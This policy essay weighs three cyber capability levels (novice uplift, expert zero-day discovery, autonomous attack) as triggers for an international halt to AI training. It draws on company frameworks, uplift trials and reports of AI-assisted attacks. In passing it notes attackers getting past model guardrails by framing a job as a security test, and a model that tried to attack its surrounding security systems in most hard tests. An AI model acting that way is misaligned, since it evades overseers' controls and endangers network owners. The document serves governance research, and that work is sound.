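# Where to set a cyber threshold for halting AI training: help to novices, expert-level discovery or autonomous attack

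## What a cyber halt threshold is, and the three levels proposed

A cyber halt threshold is a stated level of hacking ability at which training of more capable AI models must stop until set conditions are met. It is part of proposals for agreements between states, under which governments would fix the level in advance and, once any model reached it, require developers under their control to stop training anything stronger. Governments have to decide which observed ability should trigger the halt. A low level would stop AI development early, perhaps over harms that patching and ordinary policing could have handled, while a high level risks that the model that triggers the halt can already do the damage the rule is meant to prevent.

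There are three main candidates for the threshold. *Novice uplift* is the extra success an unskilled attacker gains from AI, compared with using other available tools. *Expert-level discovery* means finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws at the level of elite human researchers. An *autonomous end-to-end attack* is an intrusion that AI carries out from a high-level goal to the final effect without human direction. Leading AI developers already use versions of all three in their safety policies, mostly to decide what protections a model needs and very rarely to decide whether to continue training.

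### How a halt differs from a safeguard trigger

Under the more common kind of rule, a developer adds safeguards if testing shows that a model has reached the threshold, but continues training the next model. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters what users ask and receive, and perhaps limits the strongest hacking functions to vetted customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a survey by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, treats thresholds mainly as points at which a company must do more testing or add safeguards.

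OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both kinds of rule. A model that OpenAI rates High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whatever the release plans, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. This is close to a halt threshold, but it binds only OpenAI, which also writes the standard for ending the halt. An internal group advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI has since rated its model Astra Critical and, in *Path to Astra* (2026), judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

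A company can also pause training voluntarily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, after a security incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical. Smaller-scale work continued while the largest planned training run stayed on hold. Nobody outside OpenAI could have demanded that pause or extended it, and no competitor had to match it. States agreeing to a halt would have to settle beforehand who judges that a model has reached the level, which training stops, and what conditions must be met before it resumes.

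The two kinds of rule also act on different models. A safeguard restricts the model that has the dangerous ability, while a halt prevents only that model's successors. States that agree to halt at autonomous attack therefore accept that at least one model able to carry out such attacks will exist. So the threshold probably belongs some way below the ability they most fear, and the model that triggers the halt will still need safeguards. Those are hard to keep on an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run or alter it, and a halt would not restrict such a model if it were the first to reach the threshold.

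### One intrusion, from first look to damage

Security specialists describe an attack, such as one on a company that distributes electricity, as a *kill chain*, the sequence of steps that the attacker has to complete.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out who works at the company, what software it runs, and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. Much of this information is public, and collecting it takes more patience than talent.

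The attacker then has to get in. He may trick an employee into opening a file or giving up a password, or he may use a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. The code or method that takes advantage of the flaw is an *exploit*. Makers issue patches for the vulnerabilities they know about, so an old flaw works mainly on victims who are slow to install them. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability the product's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists and it works on careful victims as well. Even a zero-day may not be enough against a well-built product, which usually has more than one layer of protection. The attacker then needs an *exploit chain*, several exploits that together defeat every layer. OpenAI reports that in its tests, the model Astra built a chain that began when a browser opened a file, broke out of the sandbox (the sealed compartment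 in which a browser handles untrusted content) and ended by running commands on the computer itself.

The first machine an attacker compromises is seldom his target, so he has to spread. He gains greater privileges and moves through the network until he reaches the systems that control the power supply. The longer this takes, the more chances the defenders have to notice him. The last stage is the effect, when he steals data, encrypts files and demands a ransom, or turns off the power.

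Novice uplift can occur at any of these steps where a lack of skill would have ended the attempt. The AI explains, writes code and works out what went wrong, while a person chooses the target and keeps the attempt going. The attacker doesn't need a new flaw, because many organisations run software with old ones. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to identify the steps that stop most would-be attackers and check whether a model removes those bottlenecks.

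Expert-level discovery helps an attacker mainly at entry, and again during the spread if the attacker needs a new flaw to gain privileges. It changes which targets the attacker can reach. An electricity company that has installed every patch is reasonably safe from someone who has only old exploits, but much less safe from someone with a working zero-day chain. Whoever holds the exploit must still carry out the rest of the intrusion, and may not know how.

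Autonomous end-to-end attack requires a model to link the steps of an attack by itself. It has to choose what to try, recover when it fails, and continue until it reaches the goal. Once a model can do that, the number of attacks no longer depends on the number of people able to run them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such systems could work without rest and against many targets at once.

The three levels involve partly separate abilities, so a model may not reach them in order from novice uplift to autonomy. A model could be very good at finding flaws in a browser but unable to navigate a company network. Another could carry out whole intrusions against badly kept systems using only old exploits. How useful either model is to a beginner depends on how much the beginner must understand to direct it.

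### How testers observe the levels

To measure novice uplift, researchers run a controlled trial in which some participants attempt a task with the AI and others attempt it with a search engine or other existing tools. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results, so it depends on which tools the second group has. OpenAI counts a cyber risk as new if nobody could have caused it with tools such as those available in 2021. Amazon's threshold instead concerns uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. Under a comparison like Amazon's, last year's freely available model becomes part of the baseline. A new model that makes novices very dangerous could then show little uplift, because they were already fairly dangerous without it.

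To test for discovery, testers give the model real software and see whether it produces working exploits. To test for autonomous attack, they use a *cyber range*, a simulated network where they can test attacks safely. A run is a *full-chain completion* if the model finishes every step of the simulated intrusion.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes Zero Energy, the most demanding cyber range yet from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for models to find. With its cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

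Whether that counts as beating a *hardened target* depends on the definition. The term usually refers to a system with current patches, layered protections and active defence, but no agreed test exists. Zero Energy follows many recommended practices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The Frontier Model Forum found little consensus on best practice in security. It also cautions that ranges generally have no defenders, and an undefended network is easier to attack than the same network with a security team on duty.

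The result of a test also depends on how hard the testers try. *Elicitation* is the effort to get the best performance from a trained model through prompts, tools, computing time or further tuning. It includes *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and copies of itself to work with. It also includes setting the *token budget*, the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, which is a measure of the computing used. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. A tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have passed GPT-6.2 Astra more often than not and failed its predecessor at least half the time, although both can do the task.

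OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that succeeds in a test has crossed the threshold, but one that fails may still be able to cross it with different tools or a larger budget. A halt threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the testing effort.

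### Attackers, from novice to state agency

How much uplift a model provides depends on the attacker. The same model may greatly improve one attacker's chances of success but save another only a few hours of work. Company policies don't use a common scale of attackers, but their terms can be put in rough order.

The least skilled attackers are novices, who have little or no training and depend on tools that other people made. Amazon's "moderately skilled actor" ranks above the novice and has roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. Working professionals, including criminal groups, are the next step up, and OpenAI refers to this part of the scale when it writes of uplift to "small organizations". Elite researchers, who can find zero-days in the best-protected products, rank higher still. State agencies are at the top. They can employ such researchers, buy what they cannot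 find, and wait months inside a network for the right moment. Specialists call groups with that sort of skill and persistence *advanced persistent threats*, and many of these groups work for governments.

Most thresholds concern the lower end of this scale. The Frontier Model Forum found that company frameworks generally leave out how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might use AI, though these attackers may be able to do the most harm. There is some reason to leave them out, since they gain less from help they don't need and may pay more attention to international norms. But the omission is strange in a rule between rival states, because those states run some of the most capable hacking agencies.

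The Forum also leaves open whether to worry more about many novices who together overwhelm defenders or about one attacker who becomes able to cause enormous harm. The answer directly affects the choice of level, because expected harm depends on the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage each success does.

### What the companies' thresholds say

The table condenses the main company wordings and sorts them under the three levels. The wordings from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic are those the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026. OpenAI's date from April 2025 and are still in use. The company repeated the Critical conditions in September 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, assesses models against High and Critical. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, which added a class of "tracked"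 capability levels, as the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped the cyber category.

| Company and label | What a model at this level can do | Closest of the three levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Autonomous attack on somewhat softer targets, or discovery with no expert standard |
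| OpenAI, Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits, of every severity, for many hardened critical systems with no human involved; or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Expert-level discovery, or autonomous attack |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift to an attacker of unstated skill |
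| Microsoft, High | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Novice uplift |
| Microsoft, Critical | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities; or enables a well-resourced expert to use novel, effective strategies against hardened targets | Novice uplift, or uplift to experts |
| Amazon | Enables a moderately skilled attacker to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Uplift one tier above the novice, with discovery as the result |
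| Meta, Cyber 1 | Compromises a company-sized network, protected according to best practice, from end to end and automatically | Autonomous attack |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Expert-level discovery |
| Anthropic (until February 2026) | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks, through zero-day chains, complex malware or large, stealthy intrusions | Any of the three |

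Meta also has a level, Cyber 3, for fraud and scams large enough to do widespread economic damage. None of the halt proposals includes an equivalent level.

Several of these entries join different abilities with "or". Under OpenAI's policy, a model can be Critical because it finds zero-days in hardened systems, even if it has never completed an intrusion. A model that runs novel attacks on hardened networks is also Critical, even if it can't produce exploits of every severity. Microsoft's Critical level covers a wider range, from helping a beginner with a major vulnerability to helping a well-funded expert team attack a hardened target. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "Critical" alone which of these abilities a model has.

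The same label can also have different meanings in documents from one company. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, describes High as covering models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The corresponding clause in the framework itself covers models that automate operations end to end. Assisting takes much less capability than automating, so a model could meet the December description well before it met the framework's.

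A company can reasonably combine abilities in this way. If both call for the same protections, covering them together is cautious, and adding safeguards a few months early does little harm. A halt is far more disruptive, and the parties to it would not trust one another's interpretation of the agreement. One government could declare the threshold crossed because a model had found a zero-day, while another kept training because no model had completed an attack. Meta's separate numbering shows that a policy can distinguish discovery from autonomous attack, and a halt agreement would need to do the same.

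### Two tests for a halt threshold

A cyber halt threshold should separate models that make catastrophe markedly more likely from those that don't. It is too low if it stops training over a rise in petty crime, and too high if it lets training continue on a model that can disable a power grid.

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its governance framework sets a lower bar for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident, yet the framework's top cyber tier uses the Critical wording almost word for word. The same description of ability is therefore tied to two definitions of disaster whose financial thresholds differ more than a hundredfold, so a government can't tell from the wording alone how much harm to expect from a model that meets it.

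The other test is whether rival states could agree on the level. They would need wording that both sides interpret the same way, evidence that each could obtain or accept, and some reason to think that stopping served their own interests. Current thresholds do badly on wording because they are full of terms such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves how much uplift these terms imply. The commentary on Google DeepMind's framework likewise finds that it relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. That is workable for a company's safety policy, but not for an agreement between two governments that suspect each other of cheating.

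A level may pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, expert-level discovery might closely track the risk of catastrophe but still make a poor treaty term if the only convincing proof that a model had reached it were a set of working zero-days that no government would show to a rival.

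## The case for halting at novice uplift, and the evidence that it has already come

One argument for halting at novice uplift is that unskilled people far outnumber experts, so a model that turns even a small share of them into competent attackers could add more danger than one that makes experts better. Suppose a country has 100 elite hackers and 100,000 people who would break into computers if they knew how. A model that makes 1% of the second group competent adds 1,000 attackers. They won't be as good as the elite, but most of their victims can't keep out even a mediocre attacker.

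Those victims have been fairly safe so far because skilled attackers are rare. *Offense at Scale*, an essay by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, calls this protection "attacker scarcity". A software firm with 50 employees seldom faces an expert intrusion, however poor its defences, because the people capable of one have more valuable targets. If AI makes the difficult steps easy, attackers can spare the effort to go after the small firm too. Defenders also have to check every change and every alert, because an attacker needs only one weak point. Hospitals and schools are frequent targets with little money for security, and *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that they may struggle to keep pace.

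An early line also gives a government time, which it could use to replace old systems and get hospitals patched. The model that triggers a halt still exists afterwards, so a government that stops at novice uplift is left with a model that helps beginners rather than one that attacks by itself. Irregular adds that a model can change the economics of hacking just by speeding up the steps where attackers used to get stuck, without carrying out a whole intrusion. A test that counts completed intrusions would miss that effect.

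The case for halting at novice uplift is weakened by the limited harm each attack does. A thousand extra break-ins at poorly secured companies would hurt those companies badly, but they wouldn't obviously add up to a national disaster. Still, if novice uplift reliably came well before the more dangerous abilities and could be measured in time, it might be worth halting there for the warning alone.

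### How researchers measure uplift

A trial of uplift has to specify whom the AI is helping and what harm they are trying to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares an attacker's existing skill, money, tools and access to a ladder. AI adds rungs, and the harm becomes feasible once the ladder is tall enough.

A biology trial shows how researchers can measure novice uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled a genetic engineering workflow. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. The control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI models on its devices and network. The other group had the same internet access plus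 the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so the groups didn't differ in how well they had learned to write prompts.

The result of such a trial depends partly on what counts as success. CSIS reports that the AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the multistage laboratory work. In another study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, lists a similar contrast. In a study done entirely on computers, 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. So AI helped people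 a great deal with written work but made little measurable difference to their laboratory work.

An attacker does all of the hacking at a keyboard, with no lab work, so a good plan is closer to a finished attack than it is in biology. But a beginner who has learned to scan a network may still have no idea what to do with the results. A trial of novice hackers therefore has to record how far each person gets as well as whether anyone completes the attack.

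### The RAND trial

The AI Security Institute commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American research nonprofit. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Half had access to AI. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, which participants had to work through from beginning to end. The AI models, among the best of 2025, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

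On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This fits findings from other kinds of work, where AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could have produced differences of that size.

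The trial may have been too small to settle the question. Suppose 30 percent of novices finish a chain without AI and 48 percent finish with it. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 110 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. To detect a rise of 5 points, it needs nearly 1,400 in each. RAND had about 80 people with AI and 80 without, before dividing them by skill. A null result from a trial of that size is weak evidence that AI gave no help, and 18 points is only a rough estimate of how much it helped.

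Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most clearly at the start of the chains, which they call "onboarding" uplift. It gave them some basic skills and perhaps the motivation to carry on, but it did not improve their performance equally on every later task. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither figure was statistically significant, and both exclude people who gave up.

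Refusals also held the AI group back. Half of its members had a model decline to answer, and 40 percent of those needed at least three follow-ups. RAND therefore measured a model together with its safeguards, which is the right test of what a customer can do today. It is less useful for setting a halt threshold, which concerns what the model could do for an attacker who has removed the safeguards or stolen the model. The biology trial came closer to measuring that because its classifiers were off.

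On this evidence, beginners with a 2025 chatbot got started more easily but still usually failed. A government applying a threshold at the end of 2025 would probably have concluded that novice uplift had not arrived.

That conclusion was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The human participants had eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges. The prompts to Claude Code contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when processes hung.

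No novices took part in this test and there was no control group, so it produced no new figure for uplift. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do what the participants in their earlier human trial could not. It's a good inference, because the agent left so little for a person to do. The challenges were easier than real life in one respect, though, because the target machines were vulnerable by design and nobody was defending them. In one case a model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning about real systems that victims have only partly cleaned up after an intrusion.

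The two RAND studies can be used to argue for an early threshold. The participants had the frontier models of August 2025, and by April 2026 generally available models could do the entire exercise. A state that waited for statistically significant uplift before acting would have missed most of the period in which a halt could have prevented that uplift.

### Who is using AI to attack

If beginners can now carry out attacks, some of them presumably do. But a rise in AI-assisted attacks reflects novice uplift only if it comes from people who couldn't attack before. It could also come from experienced attackers who now work faster, or from the same people making more attempts with no greater success.

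*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case of AI helping a novice attacker, which is also one of the earliest. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a single month. He gave the agent his preferences and a cover story. It scanned thousands of the remote-access points that employees use to reach company networks, broke into some, stole passwords and data, wrote malware and drafted ransom demands of up to $500,000. Anthropic, whose agent he used, discovered the campaign and called the method "vibe hacking". The paper also mentions ransomware sellers with no expertise in cryptography, which ransomware depends on.

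Two differences may explain why one weak hacker managed this months before RAND's participants, with newer models, failed at exercises. He had an agent, while they had chatbots. He could also choose his victims, while they had to break a particular target. A criminal who scans thousands of machines can ignore any he can't break into, so a trial with fixed targets may understate how much AI helps a real beginner.

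The best source of numbers beyond this one criminal is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 on how dangerous AI had made its user. The share with a score of medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. More users of low and middling skill were asking for help inside live networks, whereas previously they had mostly asked for help with preparation.

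They also found that users' skill was a poor predictor of how dangerous they were. The correlation between a user's technical sophistication and the rest of the score was 0.28, so sophistication accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest. We would expect this if AI were supplying the skill. But Claude graded sophistication from each user's prompts and tools, and a professional who writes lazy prompts may look like a beginner. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most users still wanted help with early steps such as writing malware, and only 54 of the 832 used the model to move from one machine to another inside a network. The study is decent evidence that less skilled attackers now attempt harder things, but it doesn't show how many of them would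 have stayed out of crime without AI.

Criminals can also buy AI tools from one another. The security company Trellix found an advertisement on a crime forum for APEX AI, an attack-planning service with no content restrictions. The customer enters a target's internet address, and the seller promises planning at the level of a state hacking group. The advertisement shows that the seller expects to find buyers, but not that the product works or that the buyers are beginners.

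Other security companies mostly describe people who were already cybercriminals. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code for weeks at a time, something previously seen mainly in state-sponsored work. Google Cloud reports that AI lowers the barrier to developing exploits, but it also calls the technology an "expert-level" force multiplier, which suggests that it most helps people who already have some skill. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on a customer base of more than 625,000 organisations, finds that attackers are carrying out familiar operations faster, but it finds only limited evidence of entirely new types of attack. All these companies sell protection and have some interest in alarming their customers, so Sophos' relatively unalarming finding probably deserves extra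 weight.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Official warnings became much more urgent in the autumn. In September Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division told CyberScoop that the bureau was seeing "an exponential increase in the use of AI" by states and criminals. He said AI was "taking actors to the next level", which describes existing attackers getting better.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected a surge of incidents. Software makers were finding and fixing vulnerabilities at a startling rate, with more than a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation.

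Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to its account, summarised in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs written for authorised security testing that let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The frameworks cost little to run, and they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though that could change if someone writes a stealthier one.

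The British statement supports "more attacks" and "faster attackers" quite well, but it offers less evidence of new attackers. The agency described "an uplift in capability", but it also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. Those capabilities may still be new to beginners, who aren't typical attackers. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This fits the head-count argument, in which the danger falls on organisations that neglect the basics, but it also suggests better security as an obvious remedy that doesn't involve halting AI training.

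The FBI went further on skill, saying in an alert of 13 November that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once (reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning*, 2026). ARTEX is a free framework that a developer released in July for authorised testing. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the program's AI agents turn it into commands. One set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

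That sentence about minimal expertise describes what the tool makes possible. It would nearly settle the matter if it also described the attackers, but the users whom investigators have identified are not beginners. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) names two of them. Microsoft attributed one ARTEX campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, which tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts at cloud services. In several cases it went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike tied a second campaign to Vapor Panda, a group based in China, which targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine. Both campaigns are examples of capable attackers working faster and more widely.

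On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning about such tools, covering attacks since at least October on governments, police and critical infrastructure. It gave no count of incidents. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI also did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. CISA described the same methods reaching more organisations sooner. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the runs. The warning is therefore good evidence of more attacks, but provides very little evidence about whether novices are behind them.

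ARTEX has spread. The Hacker News reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the program on 8 October. Security researchers run some of the panels, so the count is an upper limit on the number of attackers with visible panels. Other attackers may keep theirs hidden.

There is strong evidence that AI can make a beginner dangerous, at least against neglected systems, but little evidence that large numbers of beginners have taken up hacking. This may be partly because breaking in is only one part of the crime. An extortionist must also be willing to commit it, collect the money and avoid prison, and AI helps less with those. It may also be too early to tell, since ARTEX is only five months old and investigators usually learn who was behind an attack long after it happens.

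### Can a threshold already crossed trigger anything?

The main objection to this level is that AI models have already reached it. A threshold is supposed to give warning, and one set at novice uplift in December 2026 would come too late, because RAND demonstrated that uplift with models from April.

If states agreed to halt at novice uplift and the condition was already met, training would have to stop on the day the agreement took effect. Some people would welcome an immediate halt, but governments that might accept a conditional limit on future models could well refuse one. Companies have faced a smaller version of this choice. Irregular notes that OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking as a precaution, without waiting for proof that it could automate whole attacks. OpenAI added safeguards because of the rating and went on to train stronger models.

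An immediate halt would also leave the existing uplift in place, because attackers would keep the models they already have. According to the FBI, attackers who run ARTEX mostly use Chinese models, above all the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash family, which showed no guardrails once the user presented the job as a security test. A halt could stop the uplift from growing, since cheap open-weight models would otherwise soon match today's best models. But a halt at either of the higher levels would also provide some of that benefit.

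Supporters of an early line can answer by setting it at a measured amount of uplift. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is getting close. The AI company Magic already has such a threshold for experts, which applies when a model cuts an expert's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. For novices, states could agree to halt when those with AI complete a specified attack chain 30 percentage points more often than those with only the internet. Fixing the control group's tools in advance, and excluding all AI from them, would prevent older models from raising the baseline and hiding the change.

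Such a rule would be clear but slow to apply. RAND published its results at least eight months after its first participants started, and by then the models in the trial were obsolete. A trial large enough to measure the uplift properly would probably take longer. The measure also stops being useful once an agent can complete the chain by itself. Nearly everyone with AI then finishes, while nearly everyone without it fails, so the uplift approaches 100 points and a much stronger model would score about the same.

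States could save time by letting the agent attempt the chain without a novice, as RAND did in its second study. That test takes hours, and many governments could repeat it, but it measures autonomous attack rather than help to novices.

Jackson and colleagues propose instead to use a *Bayesian network*, a model that links the probabilities of many connected events, to combine test results with evidence about attackers, defences and losses. The threshold could then be a level of estimated harm. This is sensible for a company or a regulator, because it counts a beginner's improved chances only to the extent that they lead to damage. Rival governments would have much more trouble using it, because each could dispute the other's figures for how many attackers there are and how often they succeed. They might then disagree about whether the same AI model had crossed the threshold.

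The other way to fix this threshold is to specify the kind of target. A halt would begin when a beginner could break into a well-maintained company network or a power grid, and break-ins at neglected systems would not count. Magic's policy again comes close. One of its conditions is that an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, given three months and $1 million of computing, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. "Substantial" needs a number, but the rest of the condition is unusually concrete.

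This version fits the evidence better. The attacks of autumn 2026 mainly targeted familiar weaknesses, and no public case shows a beginner using AI to take down a hardened target. This version would also leave ordinary cybercrime to patching, policing and refusals, roughly as RAND's researchers would. Aguirre and colleagues advise AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers "while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities", so they don't regard novice uplift as a reason to stop.

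However, a beginner can't contribute much to an attack on a hardened target. He doesn't know which flaw to look for or what to do when an exploit fails, and if he had to supply any of that, he would fail as RAND's participants did. The model has to do nearly all the work from a goal he types in. GPT-6.2 Astra may already be close to this, since it succeeded in every attempt on the Zero Energy range. So if the target is hard enough that the threshold hasn't been crossed, a model that can get a novice through could very nearly make the attack without him.

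## The case for halting at autonomous end-to-end attack, and how much human direction it allows

A state or a criminal gang can do only as much hacking as its people have time for. An agency with 200 skilled operators might keep a few hundred intrusions going, and each moves only as fast as its operator can read, think and type. If a model can carry out an intrusion by itself, the agency can run as many as it can pay for. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168. At that price, a million dollars buys almost 6,000 runs, and they could all happen at once if the agency had enough computing power.

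In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts by their success rate and the damage each success does. An agency that makes 100 attempts a year and succeeds in 20 percent of them gets 20 break-ins. If a model lets it make 5,000 attempts a year, it gets 500 break-ins, even if the model succeeds only half as often as the agency's staff. Help to novices also increases the number of attempts, but only in proportion to the number of people who take up hacking.

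Attacks would also speed up. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), part of the annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, judges that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change what they want. Defenders may not speed up as much. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior official at the centre, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

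A model that needs no operator can also attack when nobody has asked it to. Novice uplift does harm only if a person decides to attack, and governments can respond by arresting criminals or threatening to retaliate against other states. Neither response works on a model that breaks into somebody's network during a test. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate route to severe harm, and says it applies during internal development as well as after release. This is a reason to halt training in particular, because checks on customers can't prevent an attack by a model that hasn't been released.

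However, a model's ability to attack autonomously doesn't show how likely it is to do so unasked. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in which attacking the surrounding security systems offered a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56 percent of tests, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol also failed every run on Zero Energy, so a threshold based on that range would have let its training continue even though it was more inclined than Astra to attack without permission. Autonomous ability is a better guide to how much damage an unasked attack could do.

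### Whether this level comes too late

One objection to halting at this level is that a model that can run whole attacks would already exist. A model slightly below the level may be almost as dangerous, since an expert can help it past the few steps where it fails.

Progress has also been fast enough to leave little time between a warning and the event. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of how quickly this length doubles fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that the tests could no longer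 measure their limit.

Supporters of this threshold can reply that a halt at novice uplift would stop training over harm that countries already tolerate, such as the attacks of autumn 2026, which the National Cyber Security Centre judged largely preventable. A government that halted there would give up the benefits of better AI to prevent more of the kinds of crime it already tolerates, and would probably face strong pressure to resume.

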